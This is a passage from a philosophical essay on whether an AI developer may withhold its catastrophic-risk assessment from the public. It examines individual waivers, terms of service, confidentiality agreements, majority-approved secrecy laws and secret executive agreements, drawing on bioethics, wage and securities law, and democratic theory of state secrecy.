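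### The right not to know

The longest argument about waiving information concerns genetic tests. *The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu 2021) discusses Peter, an imaginary participant in a medical study who declines to hear whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. Defenders of a right not to know think the researchers must respect his refusal, however much they want to help him.

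The right not to know binds only particular people, such as a patient's doctors. If Jane's father tells her that he has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, she learns something about her own risk that she may not have wanted to know. But he hasn't violated her right, which she holds only against the professionals who treat her.

The usual defence of a right not to know appeals to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life, but some philosophers think this defence is self-defeating. Rhodes argues that someone who chooses ignorance leaves to chance what she could have decided, so autonomy can't be her reason for choosing it. Harris and Keywood add that a person who lacks facts relevant to her choices isn't governing herself. Savulescu made a similar argument in 2001. Even if the objection succeeds, someone could still defend the right as a protection of privacy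 or well-being.

Davies and Savulescu reply by distinguishing the decision whether to receive information from later decisions that would use it. A woman with Huntington's in her family can study the disease, learn that her risk is one in two, and decide not to take the test because she would rather live in hope. That decision can be fully informed, although it leaves her less informed when she later decides about children or a pension. The objection succeeds only if people must always make themselves as autonomous as possible, and nobody lives like that. A man needs to understand what marriage involves before he proposes, but he doesn't need a forecast of how happy he will be.

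In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman makes a stronger case against the right. He imagines a patient whose doctors sequence her genome to diagnose a rare disorder. She ticks a box refusing any unrelated findings, and the doctors then discover that she has a high risk of a colon cancer that is treatable if found early but nearly always fatal if found late. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended reporting a short list of such findings without asking patients whether they wanted them. It retreated after heavy criticism, but Berkman thinks its original recommendation was right.

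Berkman's argument applies only if medical action could prevent death or serious illness, so he leaves out Huntington's. The resident's position is much closer to Huntington's than to the treatable cancer, because she can do nothing alone. If she would rather not hear about the catastrophe, his argument gives no reason to override her. Being unable to act alone therefore makes her individual claim easier to waive.

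However, the electorate might be able to prevent the catastrophe even though the resident can't. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients who refuse information sometimes wrong other people. If a man's ignorance makes his illness worse, a publicly funded health service may have to pay more to treat him. Davies thinks this can make the refusal wrong without entitling the doctor to force the news on him. He excludes untreatable diseases, since ignorance of those adds nothing to the cost of treatment. By the same reasoning, the resident may have an obligation to learn about a danger that her vote could help to prevent, because her vote affects her neighbours. The obligation is small, since one vote has little influence, and nobody may enforce it by reading the assessment to her.

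### Publishing without forcing

The developer couldn't collect individual refusals. The woman from the Huntington's family knows enough to decide about the test, but the resident has never heard of the assessment. Asking her by letter whether she wants to know her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would reveal much of what she might have preferred not to know.

The company also could not respect each refusal by keeping quiet. If one person in a thousand would rather not know about the hazard, that is 300,000 people in a country of 300 million, and staying silent for their sake would keep the other 299.7 million uninformed.

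Publication mostly avoids this conflict, because the company can make the assessment public without sending it to anyone, and the resident can choose not to read it. She would probably still hear the news, since a 10% chance of catastrophe would be front-page news and her neighbours would talk about it. On Davies and Savulescu's account, this doesn't violate her right not to know, because neither the neighbours nor the company are her doctors. Laurie, a legal scholar whom Berkman discusses, holds that the right protects the privacy of a person's own mind, so unwanted news may intrude on her even if it comes from a stranger. But Laurie allows such an intrusion if there are strong enough reasons for it. The company should then keep the intrusion as small as it can. For example, an alert on every phone would be hard to justify when nobody has to act that night.

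The company must publish its assessment even if a citizen ignores it. Similarly, a shareholder who throws away the annual report gives up her own chance to read it, but the company still owes it to the other shareholders. As Marciel argued, citizens are entitled to a fair chance to learn the facts, and a voter who gives up her own chance cannot give up anyone else's.

Individual waivers do not end the company's duty to disclose, whether the right is collective or individual. If it is a collective right of the kind Raz described, nobody holds it alone, so nobody can waive it alone. If each citizen has her own right, the company would still owe the facts to the last citizen even if all the others released it. If she released it too, the company would still owe them to the thousands of people who turned 18 the next day, because they would not have waived their rights.

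### Signing it away

Suppose the company's terms of service say that users accept every risk of the system and give up any claim to hear about it, and a user agrees without reading them. On individual grounds, she might at most release the company from volunteering the risk figure to her, and only if the terms told her what sort of danger she was agreeing not to hear about. The terms can't excuse a lie, because a company that gets her agreement by falsely implying that the risk is 1% has deceived her to get it. On the democratic ground, her agreement doesn't release the company at all, since the claim isn't hers alone to give up. On either ground, the company still has a duty to her neighbour, who has no account and hasn't agreed to the terms.

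The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about wages in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945). A bank had failed to pay a night watchman his overtime, and later paid what it owed in return for a release from any further claim. He sued anyway for the additional damages that federal wage law gave him, and the Court held that the release did not stop him. It reasoned that a person can't waive a private right "charged or colored with the public interest" if the waiver would defeat the purpose of the law that created it. The Court also thought that an employer shouldn't gain an advantage over competitors because its workers were more willing to sign releases. By the same reasoning, a developer whose users waive disclosure shouldn't gain an advantage over a rival that publishes its risks.

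Securities law has a similar rule. Section 14 of the Securities Act of 1933 voids any term that binds a buyer of securities to waive compliance with the Act. An investor may leave the prospectus unread, but she can't sign away the seller's duties under the Act. The rule also protects other investors, who trade at prices that depend on what sellers disclose. Courts have generally let investors settle claims over past violations, so the rule mainly blocks advance waivers. The watchman's release also concerned past violations, so the rule in his case was stricter.

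In these cases, a person has a right that she can sue to enforce but can't freely sign away, because other people also depend on it. The resident's claim as a citizen has the same structure. But Congress created the watchman's and the investor's rights, and no statute entitles the resident to the developer's figure. The cases help explain how an unwaivable right can work, but they can't establish that the resident has one.

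An employee's confidentiality agreement is different because he already knows the figure and isn't giving up a claim to hear it. He promises not to tell anyone else, but he can't release the company from its duty to tell them. That duty still stands on both democratic and individual grounds.

The company might answer that its files are private. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, accepts that groups such as companies and clubs may have a right to privacy. She denies that governments have such a right against their own citizens, but that doesn't count against a private company. However, privacy in her sense covers only what is nobody else's business, so it doesn't cover a danger to the whole country.

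Some lawmakers have tried to stop companies from using such agreements to hide dangers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent certain safety staff from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers and prevent employment contracts from waiving that protection. Both measures cover reports to officials or within the company. They would not protect an employee who took the assessment to a newspaper, so they do more to inform regulators than citizens.

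### Whether a majority can choose not to know

One citizen can't release the developer from its duty to all citizens, but perhaps they can do so together, through the procedure they use for other collective decisions. They already accept some ignorance in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date. People can support a public rule that lets the police keep such dates secret, even though they don't know the dates themselves.

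According to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defends some secrecy on these lines, arguing that a secret can be justified if it is necessary and the decision to keep it is public. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes a fuller test that Thompson developed with Amy Gutmann. Under this test, the government may hide a policy's details, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding something. Citizens must be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review its details afterwards.

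A law that kept the instructions for causing a catastrophe secret could easily pass this test, because citizens can debate the law without seeing them. It would be much harder to defend a law that hid the size of the risk so that voters wouldn't demand a ban. Voters who heard that reason would suspect that the risk was large and demand a ban at once. Kant thought that a political principle is unjust if it would fail once made public. The encyclopedia points out that his test is unreliable if the only question is whether publicity would defeat a plan, since publicity would also defeat the police operation. But people who want the police to succeed can accept a rule about dates, whereas voters have no reason to accept a rule designed to manage their votes.

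Mokrosinska goes further than Thompson, arguing that secrecy can be an exercise of democratic authority rather than an exception to it.

1. A democratic decision binds citizens because of how they and their representatives reached it, not because its content is good.
2. Citizens therefore don't have to assess the content of each decision in order to authorise it.
3. If they don't have to assess the content, they don't have to know it.
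4. So they can authorise decisions whose content the state keeps from them.

On this view, citizens who have authorised the state to classify something should not try to find it out. Mokrosinska applies this only to policies that stay within rules citizens have set, do not violate values such as justice and equality, and allow somebody to call officials to account. She also defends only shallow secrets, meaning those that citizens know exist. An order not to look at a file can't guide people who have never heard of the order, so it has no authority over them.

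California, New York and Illinois already keep some risk reports from the public by exempting developers' summaries from public records laws. Elected legislatures chose this secrecy openly, and it is shallow because anyone can learn from the statutes that the summaries exist. The exemptions meet Thompson's requirement of later review less well, because they have no end date.

The exemptions waive less of the developer's duty than they seem to. They stop the public from obtaining the summaries from the state, but they don't require the developer to keep the information secret. Likewise, a legislature that doesn't let friends sue each other over broken promises hasn't made it right to break them. To waive the duty, a legislature would have to decide, openly and after debate, that the public should do without developers' estimates of catastrophic risk.

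Even that would be hard to support with Mokrosinska's argument. She explains why a citizen can be bound by a decision whose details she doesn't know. But a citizen considering whether to demand a ban is helping to make the next decision, and she can't do that well without the figure, even if she accepts past decisions on trust.

Sagar worries instead about who controls the reasons for secrecy. An official who says that disclosure would be harmful can add that explaining the harm would be harmful too. Citizens then debate whether to allow a secret they know almost nothing about. Sagar notes that for about half a century American governments refused to reveal even general information about the intelligence budget. A regulator would make the problem worse if it relied on the developer to say what was dangerous, because the company would in effect be judging its own request for secrecy.

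### Later majorities and people without a vote

No majority can bind later majorities forever, so citizens must be able to repeal a secrecy law. A right to vote again is not enough in practice, because the law may hide the best reason for repealing it. Suppose 60% of voters support secrecy because they think the risk is 1%, and half of them would change their minds if they knew it was 10%. Publishing the true figure would reduce support to 30%, but the law keeps the reports containing it closed, so support stays at 60%.

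An expiry date would help, since legislators would have to defend the law again every few years, but a threshold would help more. The law could keep reports closed unless an estimate exceeds 1%, and then require the developer to publish the estimate at once. Citizens would know that any estimate they had chosen not to hear was 1% or lower, much as the woman from the Huntington's family knows her odds before she declines the test. This would work only if someone independent checked the estimates, because otherwise a developer could keep its reports closed by reporting 0.9%.

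A majority also can't waive what its opponents are owed as individuals. If the couple deciding whether to have a child voted against the secrecy law, they haven't released the company from its duty to them, just as a patient doesn't waive her claim to her results when the rest of her ward votes to withhold them. The majority may decide that some other aim, such as preventing a run on food and fuel, matters more than the couple's claim. The couple still have that claim, so the majority needs a reason strong enough to justify their loss. No vote can justify lying to them, and a law that let the company stay silent wouldn't let it keep advertising a risk of 1%.

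People who could not vote on the decision, such as the teacher abroad and the girl of 16, have not waived the duty to inform them. If the law withholds only dangerous instructions, they lose nothing they had a claim to. But if it hides the risk to prevent panic at home, voters are protecting their own peace of mind by keeping information from people who might want to plan or to press their own governments to act. The vote does not weaken those people's claim to an honest estimate of the risk.

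### A secret agreement with the executive

Suppose the developer's risk reports are kept closed by a secret agreement between the president and the developer instead of by a public law. On individual grounds, the duty to disclose remains, because two people can't agree to cancel what one of them owes to a third.

On the democratic ground, the company owes the facts to citizens, and the president at least represents those citizens. But a president who secretly agrees that the company can withhold the facts is like a lawyer who secretly agrees with the other side to drop her client's case. The lawyer betrays her client, who can still demand what is hers. The president's agreement fails Thompson's test because the decision to keep the secret is also secret, and it falls outside Mokrosinska's defence, which doesn't cover secrets that citizens don't know exist.

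The president might plead necessity. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, examines this plea through cases such as Poland's refusal to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. Polish leaders saw the alliance with the United States as protection against Russia and the secrecy as part of what it required. She argues that necessity can't give a government authority to break the principles that limit it. A government might promise to break them only when a threat is grave enough, but a new kind of threat can always be a reason to lower that threshold, so the promise doesn't limit it much.

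*Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives a British example of how this can happen. The government could veto disclosure in exceptional cases, and used that power to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that requests for the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

Mokrosinska doesn't rule out necessary secrets. Following the philosopher David Owen, she distinguishes justifying an act from vindicating it. An act is justified if the reasons for it hold in advance. It is vindicated if it was wrong but the community, looking back, has no reason to regret it. Suppose the president and the company hide the assessment for three weeks because it would lead thieves to a weakness that lets them copy the system, and the company repairs the weakness in that time. Citizens might well be glad that nobody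 told them. But the company owed them the facts throughout, and it has to publish the assessment once the repair is finished, because citizens can't judge whether to regret a secret they have never heard of.
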